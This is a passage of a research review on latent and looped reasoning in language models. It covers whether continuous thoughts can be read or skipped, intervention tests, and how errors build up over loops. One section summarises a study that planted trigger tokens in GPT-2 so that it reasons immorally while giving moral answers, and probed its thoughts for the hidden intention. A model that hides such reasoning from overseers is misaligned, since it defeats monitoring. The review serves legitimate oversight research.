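The thoughts also improved performance less than earlier comparisons implied. CODI's developers had reported 55.6% on GSM8K for a Llama model of this size, against 30.9% for a separate model trained only on answers. The answer-only model never saw the written solutions, so the comparison mixes the benefit of the thoughts with that of better training data. Cywinski and colleagues instead trained one model that could answer directly, write out its reasoning or use continuous thoughts. It scored 36.7% when it answered directly, 41.6% with thoughts and 42.1% with written reasoning. The thoughts raised its score more on MultiArith, a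 test with simpler problems, from 67.8% to 83.3%, but did not help on common-sense questions.

### Thoughts that a model can skip

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained Coconut and CODI on two base models, GPT-2 and the same Llama model. They then forced each model to answer after zero to five of its six latent thoughts. On two logic tests, ProntoQA and ProsQA, the models rarely needed any thoughts to reach the answer they would have given with all six. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of it.

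Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained models that could answer in all three ways. Coconut did equally well on the logic tests with and without thoughts, and CODI's two scores differed by at most 0.4 points. This fits the earlier finding that Coconut did almost as well on ProsQA with fixed pause tokens. It also makes ProsQA a poor test for latent reasoning, although Coconut's developers had interpreted its thoughts there as a search along several paths at once. The models might still search when they have thoughts, or while they read the question, but they don't need the thoughts to do well.

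Every model needed at least some of its thoughts on grade-school mathematics, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for whole solutions in the thoughts on these problems. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes per crossword and 5 per sudoku, and the task is to find how long she spent on 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In Coconut's thoughts, the output map ranked 30 first at one position, 40 first at a later one, and 70 first later still.

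They automated this with a search that starts from the answer and works backwards through the ten highest-ranked tokens at each thought. A step counts only if the numbers it needs appear earlier, in the thoughts or the question. The search found a complete valid solution for 65 to 93% of the problems the models answered correctly, depending on the model. As a check, they ran the same search for solutions to five other problems of equal length, and found at least one of them only 2 to 8% of the time. When the models answered incorrectly, the search found a correct solution 24 to 36% of the time.

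The 93% comes from Coconut on GPT-2. The other three models scored 65 to 71%, and only 8 to 17% when the search could not take numbers from the question. The thoughts therefore mostly contain the results of steps. Operators such as + and × rarely appear, so a reader sees 30, 40 and 70 and has to work out how they relate. The Jacobian lens has a similar limitation on ordinary models.

An overseer usually won't have a correct solution to search for. In their second method, Dilgren and Wiegreffe guess which calculation could have produced the number at each thought, then change the question to test the guess. If the question is changed so that Carmen takes 11 minutes per crossword, for instance, the 30 should become 33. For Coconut on GPT-2, this method recovered a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three tests, and for 67% when it had to pass all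 three. It found chains less often for wrong answers, by up to 62 percentage points, so a missing chain could be a useful warning.

Moving Coconut from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model lowered the recovery rate by up to 49 points, whereas CODI's rate hardly changed. The same training method can therefore produce quite different levels of readability, though it is too early to call this a trend with model size. Because the recovery test edits the question rather than the thought, it can show that a thought tracks a calculation, but not that the answer depends on the thought.

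### The same patterns without recurrence

In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) asked whether readable numbers depend on feeding vectors back. They compared Coconut and CODI, both on GPT-2, with a control trained on Coconut's curriculum that used learned pause tokens instead of fed-back vectors. The control processes its pause tokens in a single forward pass, with no recurrence.

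On math problems, the logit lens revealed correct intermediate values more often in the control than in CODI. On ProsQA, the control also showed the pattern that researchers had taken for a search. In every model, the order of the thoughts matched the order of the written steps much less closely at later steps.

These results count against the claim that recurrence produces a readable chain of steps, but they are fairly good evidence that latent reasoning is no more alien than a forward pass. The control is an ordinary forward pass with some extra positions, and the logit lens shows the same sort of content in both.

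Aswal and colleagues then removed the thoughts or pause tokens from each trained model and measured accuracy:

| Model | ProsQA, intact | ProsQA, removed | Mathematics, intact | Mathematics, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut with mixed training stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Pause-token control | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

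Coconut and CODI clearly depend on their thoughts for mathematics, but these numbers probably overstate how much reasoning happens in the thoughts. Without its thoughts, Coconut scores 7.7%, well below the 16.5% that GPT-2 scored when it was trained to answer immediately, so some of the drop must come from running the model in a condition it never trained for. In the third row, removing the thoughts unexpectedly improved the score. That model's training sometimes returned to other stages of the curriculum, and the earliest stages have written steps. Without its thoughts, the model may have gone back to writing out its steps, though Aswal and colleagues do not establish this.

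Aswal and colleagues also ran each model on a different problem, restored its thoughts from the original problem, and measured how much of the original answer returned. On mathematics, restoring all the thoughts together recovered more of the original answer than restoring the question did, in both versions of Coconut and in CODI. On ProsQA, restoring the thoughts had no effect. But many answers changed when they greatly amplified the directions in Coconut's ProsQA thoughts to which the training loss was most sensitive. They conclude that the thoughts' influence on the answer is a matter of degree, and that a model may have a second way of reaching the answer that it uses when the thoughts are missing.

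### Giving a model another problem's thoughts

Removing thoughts can break a model for reasons unrelated to their content. *CALR* (2026) gives an extreme example from Render-of-Thought, a latent reasoner that works with images of text. Removing or randomising its latent vectors cut accuracy from 43% to 1%. Replacing them with the vectors from a different problem left it at 42%, and using the same constant vectors for every problem left it at 43%. The model needed suitable vectors in those positions, but they did not have to contain information about the problem. Someone who ran only the removal test would have concluded that the model relied heavily on its latent reasoning.

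In *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026) built a better test from pairs of nearly identical questions. In the first question, Ann is 9 and her brother is twice her age, and the model has to work out how old he will be in 3 years. The answer is 21. In the second, Ann is 8, so the answer is 19. They ran a model on the second question, saved its latent thoughts and inserted them while the model answered the first. An answer of 19 meant that the model had followed the inserted thoughts, and 21 meant that it had followed the question.

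Across 824 pairs, a model that wrote out its reasoning followed the inserted steps 97% of the time, while CODI followed the inserted thoughts 32% of the time and Coconut 7%. Some of the inserted thoughts were already wrong, so it is fairer to count only pairs where the model could answer both questions correctly by itself. On those pairs, CODI followed the inserted thoughts 68% of the time and Coconut 19%.

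Ouali and colleagues also decoded the inserted thoughts in pairs where the changed number altered an intermediate value. Coconut's thoughts showed the twin's values in 45% of these pairs, but its answer matched the twin's in only 9%. For CODI, the figures were 25% and 40%. So Coconut often doesn't use thoughts that can be decoded, while CODI often uses thoughts that the readout fails to decode. The readout took only the top token at each position, and one that considered more tokens would probably have found more of the twin's values in CODI's thoughts.

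Coconut's failure may be worse for an overseer than unreadable thoughts, which are at least recognizable as unreadable. The overseer could mistake a clear sequence of steps for an explanation when those steps have no effect on the answer.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, they found that a simple linear map made continuous thoughts much more similar to the hidden states of the matching written steps. They call the thoughts faithful encodings of the reasoning, but their interventions support this less well than the similarity does. Removing every thought changed only 10.7% of answers. Inserting another problem's thoughts changed 2.5%, while inserting another problem's written steps changed 95%.

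Chang and colleagues changed 21.5 to 24.1% of answers by nudging an early thought towards the correct answer. They calculated the nudge to favour that answer, so this shows that the thought can influence the output, but not that the thought normally encodes a step.

### A chess model whose thoughts barely depend on the board

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, tested a larger model on chess. He fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on about 12,000 positions with written explanations in five sections, then used Coconut's curriculum to replace the first two sections with four continuous thoughts. Finally, he used reinforcement learning to reward the model for legal moves and, among those, for good ones.

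Reinforcement learning raised the share of legal moves on 100 test positions from 48% to 61%. It also stopped the model from announcing false checkmates, which it had done on 19 of the positions. The model's rate of finding the best move stayed at about 10% throughout.

Kshirsagar then changed what filled the four thought positions, before and after reinforcement learning:

| Contents of the thought positions | Legal moves before | Legal moves after |
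|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% | 58% |
| One average vector for every board | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of the usual size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44% | 57% |
| Padding tokens | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

The 58% differs from the 61% because of small numerical variations between runs. Only the zeros, which the model had never received in those positions, did severe damage.

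He also fitted a Jacobian lens to the model. On written chess reasoning, the lens identified the piece the model was about to mention 94% of the time at layer 28, but its output on the thoughts was close to noise. The thoughts were nearly the same for every board, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, even before reinforcement learning. There could still be small differences between boards, but the table suggests that the model would not need them.

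Kshirsagar concludes that the improvement lies in the model's weights rather than in its latent reasoning. In one sense this had to be true, because reinforcement learning changes only the weights. It is more interesting that legal play did not depend on the content of the thoughts at either stage.

However, the model had little need to reason in its continuous thoughts, because it still wrote three sections of explanation after them. When Kshirsagar replaced a third section, legal moves fell to 19% and he stopped the curriculum. He trained each version only once. The study is good evidence that a model can have continuous thoughts without reasoning in them, but poor evidence about models that can't reason anywhere else.

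Results on mathematics are less stark. Kshirsagar discusses Switch, an 8-billion-parameter latent reasoner that was tested on problems it had solved with its latent steps intact. Substituting random vectors lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, and skipping the latent steps lowered it by 19. Skipping did more harm than randomizing, as in chess, but Switch's developers took the results as evidence that the latent steps matter.

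### Several candidate steps in one vector

Researchers hoped that a continuous thought could hold several possible next steps in one vector, called superposition, whereas a written token can express only one. Superposition would make the vectors harder to read, because a readout that returns only the top token would miss the alternatives. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) looked for superposition under three training regimes and found signs of it in only one.

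The first case, Soft Thinking, involves no extra training. It feeds an ordinary model an average of token embeddings, weighted by the model's own predictions. In QwQ-32B, one token usually had nearly all the weight. Replacing the average with that token's embedding hardly changed the hidden states, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.996 between the two versions.

In the second case, GPT-2 fine-tuned on ProsQA with Coconut's method scored 99.0% with six thoughts and 96.6% with none. Under the logit lens, the final answer was the top candidate from the start, whereas in a model that wrote out its steps, the correct next step was the top candidate until the end. The fine-tuned model apparently found the answer while reading the question and then copied it from thought to thought.

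Models trained from scratch behaved differently. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained small transformers on a simplified version of the puzzle with a vocabulary of 40 symbols. A two-layer model scored 94.5% with its thoughts and 13.8% without them, so the thoughts were necessary. They were also readable and held more than one candidate. The lens gave the correct next step the highest probability, but other possible steps kept a substantial share.

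The effect disappeared as the models got deeper:

| Accuracy | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thoughts | 94.5% | 96.2% | 80.7% | 61.6% |
| Without thoughts | 13.8% | 16.0% | 62.8% | 63.0% |

A model with enough layers can solve much of the puzzle in one pass, so it has less need to feed hidden states back. This roughly fits the argument that continuous thoughts substitute for depth, although the deeper models were also worse at the task overall.

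Pretraining on text seems to matter too. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed equal mixtures of random tokens into a pretrained model and into a copy with random weights. In the last layers, the pretrained model's predictions narrowed to a few tokens, while the random copy's stayed spread out. Training to predict the next word evidently makes a model narrow its prediction to one word by the last layer, where Coconut takes its thoughts from. That may be why the thoughts of pretrained models look so much like tokens.

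We should not conclude that latent reasoning learned from scratch will generally be readable. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues never showed these models a complete written solution during latent training, but they did train them to name the first step after one thought, the second after two, and so on.

### Detecting a planted intention

Numbers and puzzle symbols are easy to recognise, but an overseer would also want to detect intentions, which may not correspond to any single token. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, trained GPT-2 with Coconut's curriculum on 10,000 social situations, each with a moral and an immoral line of written reasoning. A trigger token, T, signalled that the model should reason immorally but still give a moral answer. A second trigger, O, signalled that it should give the immoral answer instead, but only when T was also present.

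The training worked. The model gave moral answers 94.2% of the time with no trigger and 91.7% with T alone, but immoral answers 87.6% of the time with both triggers.

Ramjee then trained linear probes to distinguish thoughts produced with both triggers from thoughts produced with O alone. He tested them on thoughts produced with T alone and with no trigger, two conditions in which the model's answers look almost the same. The probe for the first thought was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell with each further thought, to 58.3% at the sixth. Ramjee interprets this as the model planning misbehaviour early and then suppressing it.

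A simpler explanation is that the probe only detected traces of T. In both the training and test comparisons, one group of prompts contained T and the other did not, so such a probe would do well in both. Those traces might fade over six thoughts without any plan or suppression. The immoral answers don't rule this out, because the model can still attend to T in the prompt when it writes its answer. Swapping the first thought between triggered and untriggered prompts would help to tell the explanations apart, but Ramjee did not intervene on the thoughts.

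The result shows that a linear probe can find safety-relevant information in fed-back vectors. The sleeper-agent probe on an ordinary model scored higher, at above 99%, but on a different model and measure. In both cases the researchers had planted the behaviour, so we can't learn much from either result about intentions that arise on their own.

### Thoughts that come with a decoder

Developers can train a readout along with the thoughts instead of searching for one afterwards. Ouali and colleagues do this in a model called FLaRe. An encoder compresses a written solution into eight vectors, and a decoder learns to reconstruct the solution from them. Given only the question, a third model learns to produce such vectors by starting from random noise and refining all eight together over several passes. FLaRe doesn't feed hidden states back one position at a time, but its vectors replace written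 reasoning as fed-back states do.

Ouali and colleagues measured the share of problems on which the thoughts revealed every intermediate result of the reference solution in the right order. For FLaRe, the share was 46.0% after its first stage of training and 48.6% after its second, compared with 38.5% for CODI and 19.1% for Coconut. It was 3.8% for a model that used pause tokens and was trained without written reasoning.

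FLaRe's larger improvement was in how often the model used the values that could be read from its thoughts. With the twin's thoughts inserted, FLaRe's decoded text showed the twin's intermediate values in 81% of pairs. In 41 to 42% of pairs, the text showed those values and the answer also followed the twin, compared with 16% for CODI and 6% for Coconut. When the text showed the twin's values but the answer didn't follow the twin, the inserted thought had usually gone wrong after the intermediate value, and the model's answer matched neither question.

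Unlike the logit lens, a trained decoder can turn a slightly faulty thought into a tidy solution. FLaRe's decoder is a language model with three times as many parameters as the model that does the reasoning. After the first stage, the decoded solutions reached the right answer 61.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 55.3% of the time. An overseer who reads the decoded text would sometimes see better reasoning than the model used.

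*J-CoT* (2026) lets the model pass only a set of coefficients from one cycle of reasoning to the next, each tied to a word in its vocabulary. Within a cycle, the layers still compute with ordinary hidden states. This limits the unreadable computation to one cycle at a time, provided that the model uses the words with the meanings a reader would give them. Confirming that would again take interventions.

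### Models that learned from written solutions

Coconut, CODI and FLaRe learned from solutions written by people or other language models, so studying them cannot establish what rewarding only answers would produce. Cywinski and colleagues chose CODI partly because its training pushes the thoughts only weakly towards language, but the same network was also learning to write out its reasoning. They warn that a model trained by pure reinforcement learning, without a teacher that writes out its reasoning, may develop more alien representations. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also say that their encouraging results may be due to training on worked solutions.

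Two of the studies included training on answers, but neither put much training pressure on the thoughts. In the chess model, the reward adjusted the words that followed the thoughts and had no direct path back through the thoughts. Kshirsagar tried a variant with such a path, but it sampled a token at each thought position instead of feeding back a vector, and only 50% of its moves were legal.

FLaRe's second stage used 100,000 questions with answers but no written solutions, and the learning signal did pass back through the thoughts. The thoughts became slightly more readable on the reading test. The model also relied on them less: it followed the twin's thoughts in 76% of the pairs it could solve, down from 91%. But the stage was short and kept pulling the thoughts towards solutions that the decoder could write, so it doesn't show what would happen without that pull.

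Like Coconut's developers, another group cited by Kshirsagar failed to build the model that would settle this. The group applied GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, to a Coconut-style model and saw no improvement. GRPO makes sampled tokens more or less likely, but a continuous thought has no sampled token to adjust.

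## Whether small errors build up over many recurrent steps

The continuous-thought models described so far take about six latent steps, and Ouro loops four times. A much longer chain could fail in a way that so few steps would hardly reveal. Suppose every step multiplies the existing deviation from the correct state by a factor g and adds a fresh error of size e. If all the errors point the same way, the total after n steps is

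e + ge + g²e + … + gⁿ⁻¹e = e(1 − gⁿ) / (1 − g)

With g = 0.5, each step halves the old errors, and the total levels off near 2e. With g = 1, old errors stay the same size, and the total after n steps is ne. With g = 1.05, each step enlarges old errors by 5%, and the total after 100 steps is about 2,600e.

| g | Total after 6 steps | Total after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0e | 2.0e |
| 0.95 | 5.3e | 19.9e |
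| 1 | 6.0e | 100e |
| 1.05 | 6.8e | about 2,600e |

After six steps, the last three rows are hard to tell apart, so a six-step experiment is weak evidence about a chain of 100.

The squared-error formula from Zou and colleagues is the same kind of series, for random errors that point in many directions. *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) applies a similar series to long reasoning chains in language models generally, so the algebra isn't specific to latent reasoning. Latent and token-based reasoning differ in g, because choosing a token sets g to zero for errors too small to change the choice.

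The fresh error, e, arises mostly because the model's layers compute a slightly wrong vector, so more precise arithmetic would not help much.

Zou and colleagues tested the effect of small errors by adding random noise to GPT-2's hidden states. When the model reasoned in text, its accuracy stayed flat until the noise was large enough to change tokens, then dropped sharply. On GSM8K, even the smallest amounts of noise lowered Coconut's accuracy. Its accuracy fell less on ProsQA, but it hardly depends on the latent thoughts there. The test supports the claim that tokens remove small errors, but every run used six latent thoughts, so it can't show whether the damage grows with the number of steps.

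Tokens also protect less against small errors when the top token is less probable. If the top token has a probability of 0.99, its score leads the runner-up's by at least 4.6. At 0.6, the lead may be only 0.4, and a small error could put the runner-up ahead.

*What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports a more direct measurement, on a model that reasons about images by generating a series of vectors. The cosine similarity between each vector and the correct one was 0.484 at the first step and 0.430 at the seventh. When the researchers supplied the correct vectors for the first six steps, the similarity at the seventh was 0.478. Errors from earlier steps did build up in this model, but over seven steps they lowered the similarity by only about 0.05. Most of the gap from a perfect score of 1 remained without them.

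### The spectral radius

A hidden state has thousands of numbers, and one step can shrink a deviation in some directions while stretching it in others. For small deviations, a matrix J describes the effect:

deviation after the step ≈ J × deviation before it

A matrix's eigenvalues are the factors by which it scales certain directions. The spectral radius is the size of the largest eigenvalue, and over many steps it takes the place of g. Every small deviation eventually shrinks toward zero if the spectral radius is below 1, while some deviations grow if it is above 1.

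Errors that eventually fade can grow first. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) gives the example of a matrix with the rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9). Both its eigenvalues are 0.9, so errors should eventually fade. But a deviation of (0, 1) becomes (5, 0.9) after one step. If we keep multiplying, it reaches about 19 times its original size at around step 9 and doesn't fall below its original size until step 55, so in a run of nine loops it would only grow.

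Buehlmaier found the same pattern in small looped blocks with random weights. Every block that settled had a spectral radius below 1. But when a block retained the same fraction of every number in the state, a single loop could always enlarge some deviation. Between 10% and 20% of the blocks had not settled after 20,000 loops, although their states stayed bounded.

The matrix also changes as the state moves, so the spectral radius describes the behaviour only near one state. Normalisation stops many states from growing without limit, whatever the radius. The linear approximation helps predict which designs are likely to be stable, but it can't replace running the model.

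### Three looped models that settle and one that keeps moving

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four looped models on 256 GSM8K problems for 128 loops, far more than usual. They measured how far the state after each loop was from the state after the last. Three models settled quickly: Huginn; Parcae, which was designed to be stable; and a one-billion-parameter Llama model that had been converted into a looped one. The state of the fourth, the smaller version of Ouro, kept changing.

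A model has settled when it reaches a fixed point, a state that the looped block returns unchanged. The layers inside the block can still change the state, but they make the same changes on every loop. If the block turns x back into x, its first layer always receives x and produces y, its second layer always receives y, and so on. Blayney and colleagues show that the attention patterns must then settle too, and in these models they did.

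A few states in Huginn never reach a fixed point. Geiping and colleagues had noticed that some circle and others drift steadily in one direction. Blayney and colleagues found such behaviour in only 0.02% of Huginn's tokens on maths questions, and in 0.14% after a long prompt that gave the model a persona. They chose the classification thresholds by eye, so these figures are approximate.

Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, also saw Huginn's states nearly converge by the end of its usual 32 loops, sooner on simple arithmetic than on programming problems. They ran each problem from 100 random starting states. Runs that ended in correct answers followed similar paths, while those that ended in wrong answers were more spread out. A model's states may therefore converge to different points when it starts from different states.

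They then trained a classifier on the states to predict whether the answer would be right. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, it scored close to 1 on the arithmetic problems and about 0.8 on the programming ones. An overseer who can't follow the reasoning could still use such a classifier as a warning.

### The same stages in every loop

The layers of an ordinary transformer tend to operate in stages. Early layers mix information between positions, middle layers build representations useful for answering questions, and late layers refine the prediction of the next token. Blayney and colleagues looked for these stages in looped models by measuring how widely attention was spread, training probes, and applying the logit lens.

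In Ouro and Parcae, each loop repeated all the stages of an ordinary model. In the converted Llama, the opening and closing layers handled the first and last stages, and the loops repeated only the middle ones. Huginn's attention matched no ordinary model the researchers knew of, which they attribute to its repeated normalisation of the residual stream. Its loops were still useful, because probe accuracy on science questions rose for about ten loops before levelling off.

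So the smaller Ouro, which applies 24 layers four times, behaves more like four 24-layer models in a row than like one 96-layer model with its stages spread over the full depth. In the later loops, its early layers also undo the next-token prediction that the previous loop ended with. Wang and Reid's lens results likewise suggested that Ouro translates its state at every loop boundary.

This mostly supports the argument, since the repeated unit looks familiar. But Ouro kept the familiar pattern only near the number of loops it was trained for. When Blayney and colleagues ran it for more loops, its stages moved steadily away from the trained pattern, while the converted Llama's stayed the same. Ouro's performance also fell beyond the trained number of loops, as Zhu and colleagues had found, whereas Geiping and colleagues had found that Huginn's held steady or improved.

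### Why input injection helps

Ouro differs from the other three models in many ways, so the comparison alone can't show why it keeps moving. Blayney and colleagues approached this by writing one loop as

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B e + R(x(t), e)

Here the matrix A carries the old state forward, e is the encoded input (not the error in the earlier formula), B determines how the input enters, and R is everything nonlinear that the layers add. In a plain residual stream without input injection, A leaves the state unchanged, so its spectral radius is exactly 1 and this linear part does not shrink or amplify old errors. With injection, the old state passes through a learned matrix, and the usual random starting values give that matrix a spectral radius below 1 in large models.

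They tested this on randomly initialised models with 12 layers. The state settled only with input injection, and then under every normalisation method they tested except Ouro's.

In one version without injection, the state's norm grew so large that each layer's update could barely change its direction. Comparing only the direction had made the state seem to settle. Anyone who checks for drift with cosine similarity alone could make the same mistake.

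Blayney and colleagues then trained a set of 140-million-parameter models based on Parcae, replacing A with a single number ρ, set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.0. During training, the number of loops varied around eight and never exceeded 16. Afterwards, they ran the models for up to 128 loops. At ρ = 1.0, the state kept growing, text prediction got worse beyond the trained depth, and the stages moved away from the trained pattern. At ρ = 0.25, all three stayed steady. This is the best evidence so far that the way a loop carries its state forward, rather than some other difference between models, can determine whether it keeps working past its training length, though the models were very small.

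We shouldn't read ρ as g, because ρ leaves out the nonlinear part. In Buehlmaier's random blocks, retaining 0.3 of the old state gave the whole loop an average spectral radius of 0.84. By the simple formula, errors would level off at about six times the error added at each step, instead of the 1.4 times implied by 0.3. Blayney and colleagues measured radii of 0.24 in Huginn and 0.45 to 0.52 in three converted models, but these too cover only the linear part. Huginn's figure is even harder to interpret, because the model normalises the state between applications of that part.

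Another way to stabilise a loop is to mix the old state with the new one. If a fraction η of the next state comes from the loop and the rest from the old state, an eigenvalue λ becomes 1 + η(λ − 1). With η = 0.5, an eigenvalue of −1.5, which reverses a deviation and enlarges it by half, becomes −0.25. *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) proves that some mixture will work whenever the real part of every eigenvalue is below 1. Mixing can't stabilise a loop with an eigenvalue of 1.05. With η = 0.5, that eigenvalue becomes 1.025, so the deviation still grows, but more slowly.

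A model's design also doesn't fully determine whether it stays accurate. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports that looped models trained to add binary numbers varied greatly between training runs. Some stayed accurate on inputs much longer than those in training, while the accuracy of others collapsed soon after the trained length. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs was 0.087 to 0.122, compared with less than 0.01 for ordinary transformers, which consistently did badly on longer inputs. Developers would therefore need to test each trained model individually.

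### Last-layer vectors as input

Continuous thoughts have a further source of error, because Coconut gives the first layer a vector from the last. The mismatch should be smaller in models that, like GPT-2, use one matrix both to embed tokens and to score them. The smaller Llama models do this, but Llama-3.1-8B uses separate matrices. Liu, Min and Cheng (2026), in *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, compared methods on three sizes of Llama and averaged the results over four tests of mathematics:

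| Method | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 29.9% | 50.5% | 61.7% |
| Coconut | 25.2% | 50.3% | 41.5% |
| Latent Thoughts Tuning | 36.4% | 52.4% | 68.8% |

Coconut roughly matched written reasoning at 3 billion parameters but fell 20 points behind at 8 billion.

Liu and colleagues' fix is to blend the hidden state with ordinary token embeddings before feeding it back:

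new input = α × hidden state + (1 − α) × average embedding of the predicted tokens

The average is weighted by the model's own probabilities. If the model gives "7" a probability of 0.8 and "8" a probability of 0.2, the second part is 0.8 times the embedding of "7" plus 0.2 times the embedding of "8". This pulls the input towards the region where real token embeddings lie. Fu and colleagues used a similar remedy for looped models, mixing the embedding of "Bob" into the state between loops.

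The method has other parts, such as using latent steps only where the model is unsure of the next word. When Liu and colleagues removed only the blending, the average fell by 8.0 points at 3 billion parameters and by 23.5 points at 8 billion, to 45.3%. With fixed pause tokens in place of the thoughts, the larger model scored 61.6%, so the unblended vectors were worse than having no content in those positions. The larger drop at 8 billion fits the explanation based on separate matrices, but only the 8-billion-parameter model has them, so its size could also be responsible.

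Coconut's thoughts in that model converged, whereas exploding errors would have spread them apart. Liu and colleagues plotted the thoughts for 20 different problems and found that they had nearly merged after two steps. A step with a very small g removes differences between states, whether they are errors or information about the problem. The same thing may have happened in Kshirsagar's chess model, whose thoughts were almost identical for every board.

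A low g is therefore not enough, because a useful step has to shrink errors and also keep states with different meanings apart. Rounding does both, because it moves each value to the nearest of several allowed values instead of moving all values to the same one.

In a side experiment to their work on theorem proving, Zhou and Li (2026), in *SCOPE*, trained a 135-million-parameter model to apply an operation, such as a permutation, to a latent state repeatedly and then read out the result. When the model fed back its plain hidden state, accuracy was between 1% and 6% on chains of more than two applications. Another version moved the state to the nearest entry in a fixed list after each step, represented its lookup keys as tokens, and was trained on gradually longer chains. Its accuracy was perfect at every length up to 16.

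The result fits the error-correction objection, but it is weak evidence about drift, because a model that fails by the third step may never have learned the task. The training method also mattered a great deal, since discrete keys needed three to four times as much training without the gradual lengthening. The experiment used one small model with two random seeds, whereas CODI, which also has no rounding, does reasonably well with six thoughts.

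### Running loops past their training length

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, examined what goes wrong inside small looped models on problems longer than those they were trained on. The main task was to start from an entity and follow a list of relations, much like finding the city where Alice's employer is based. The three-layer models learned only from final answers and followed at most 11 relations in training.

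Liang and colleagues compared two looped designs. The model that has the input injected at every loop learned to keep the current entity at a fixed position while moving through the list of relations. The model that receives the input only once learned to pass the entity from position to position. Both kept working somewhat beyond their training. In the model with input injection, the logit lens still recovered every intermediate entity on inputs of 15 tokens, compared with at most 12 in training.

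On inputs of 30 tokens, that model took the correct next step only 5.5% of the time between the 12th and 19th relations. Liang and colleagues then replaced its current state with the state from the same loop of a run on just the first 20 tokens, and accuracy rose to 83.6%. The layers could still follow a relation, but the state they received had degraded. But both states had been through the same number of loops, so some of the damage must have come from the longer prompt rather than from errors building up from loop to loop.

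The model without injection also got worse along the chain. On lists of 29 relations, its peak probability for the correct entity fell from 0.982 at the 5th relation to 0.713 at the 16th.

Neither model was good at recovering from a mistake. If each step has a probability h of going wrong and the model never recovers, the probability that K steps are all correct is

(1 − h)ᴷ

If h is 1%, this is 74% for 30 steps and 37% for 100. Written reasoning follows the same formula if the model doesn't notice its mistakes, but a written mistake stays in the text, where the model can return to it. In the model with injection, each new entity replaces the last. The model without injection keeps earlier entities, but mostly in a form it can no longer use.

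Liang and colleagues demonstrated this last point by comparing a newly computed entity with the same entity several loops later. The logit lens still identified the older entity 96.9% of the time, but when the model had to apply the next relation to it, the score for the correct result fell from 0.650 to 0.038. Adding a particular direction to the old state raised the score to 0.698, and subtracting that direction from a fresh state lowered it to 0.031. The same direction worked at other positions, including some beyond the training length.

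A state that the tools read correctly but the model can't use is less worrying than one that the model can use but the tools misread. Still, someone who saw the right entity in the readout could wrongly assume that the model was using it.

### Ordinary depth compounds errors too

*Can Test-Time Reconstruction Close the Loop on Latent Reasoning?* (2026) argues that latent states fed back into a model differ from the hidden states inside a single forward pass, because later computation depends on them and any distortion can carry forward. But in an ordinary model, layer 31 depends on the output of layer 30 in much the same way. The model's residual stream also carries the old state forward in full, as a loop does when ρ is 1.

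Ordinary models work despite small errors because they always run with the same number of layers as in training, and training has adjusted the later layers to the errors the earlier ones tend to make. A looped model is protected in the same way when it runs the number of loops used in training, and so is Coconut with its usual six thoughts. I think this answers most of the drift objection as it applies to current models. The objection still applies when a developer trains with few loops and runs many more, which is the practice Arike was worried about.

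Most open models loop far fewer times than that. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen et al., 2026) describes the 20-billion-parameter Loopie as the most powerful open looped transformer, and Loopie loops only twice. Huginn, which typically runs 32 loops, is an exception.

### What a settled state can still compute

A looped model can be designed and trained to be stable, as Parcae and the converted Llama show. The drawback is that once the block returns its input unchanged, further loops compute nothing new. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) includes rules that stop the loop when the state or the prediction has stabilised, to avoid wasting computing power.

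A model can also settle after losing the answer. Buehlmaier trained a small model to copy a symbol across several positions in eight loops. Training made its fixed point more stable, lowering the spectral radius from 0.84 to about 0.72. Yet the model answered correctly only within a few loops of the eighth, while it was still approaching the fixed point, and had lost the answer by the time it got there.

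The problem seems milder with continuous thoughts. *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that later latent steps mostly revise answers the model is already considering, with diminishing gains. It also reports that the model can lose a better answer from an earlier step if it runs all of them.

To reason for hundreds of steps, a latent chain would have to keep changing without drifting. This is possible in principle, because a state can stay within bounds without settling, and Liang and colleagues' models did progress from one relation to the next. But the chain would also have to remember its earlier results, and long memory tends to preserve errors too. In one of Buehlmaier's blocks, 31 of the 32 numbers at each position kept half their value from loop to loop and one kept 99%. That one number raised the spectral radius from 0.90 to 0.99, and the block took 1,535 loops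 to settle instead of 168. A model could avoid this trade-off by storing its results in discrete states that correct themselves, but people might not be able to read those states.

### Drift and readability

A stable state may still be hard to read. Liang and colleagues also trained models to multiply a running value by a series of numbers, adding 1 each time and keeping only the remainder after division by 50. The model with input injection gave correct answers on inputs longer than those in training, but the logit lens recovered the early running values only weakly.

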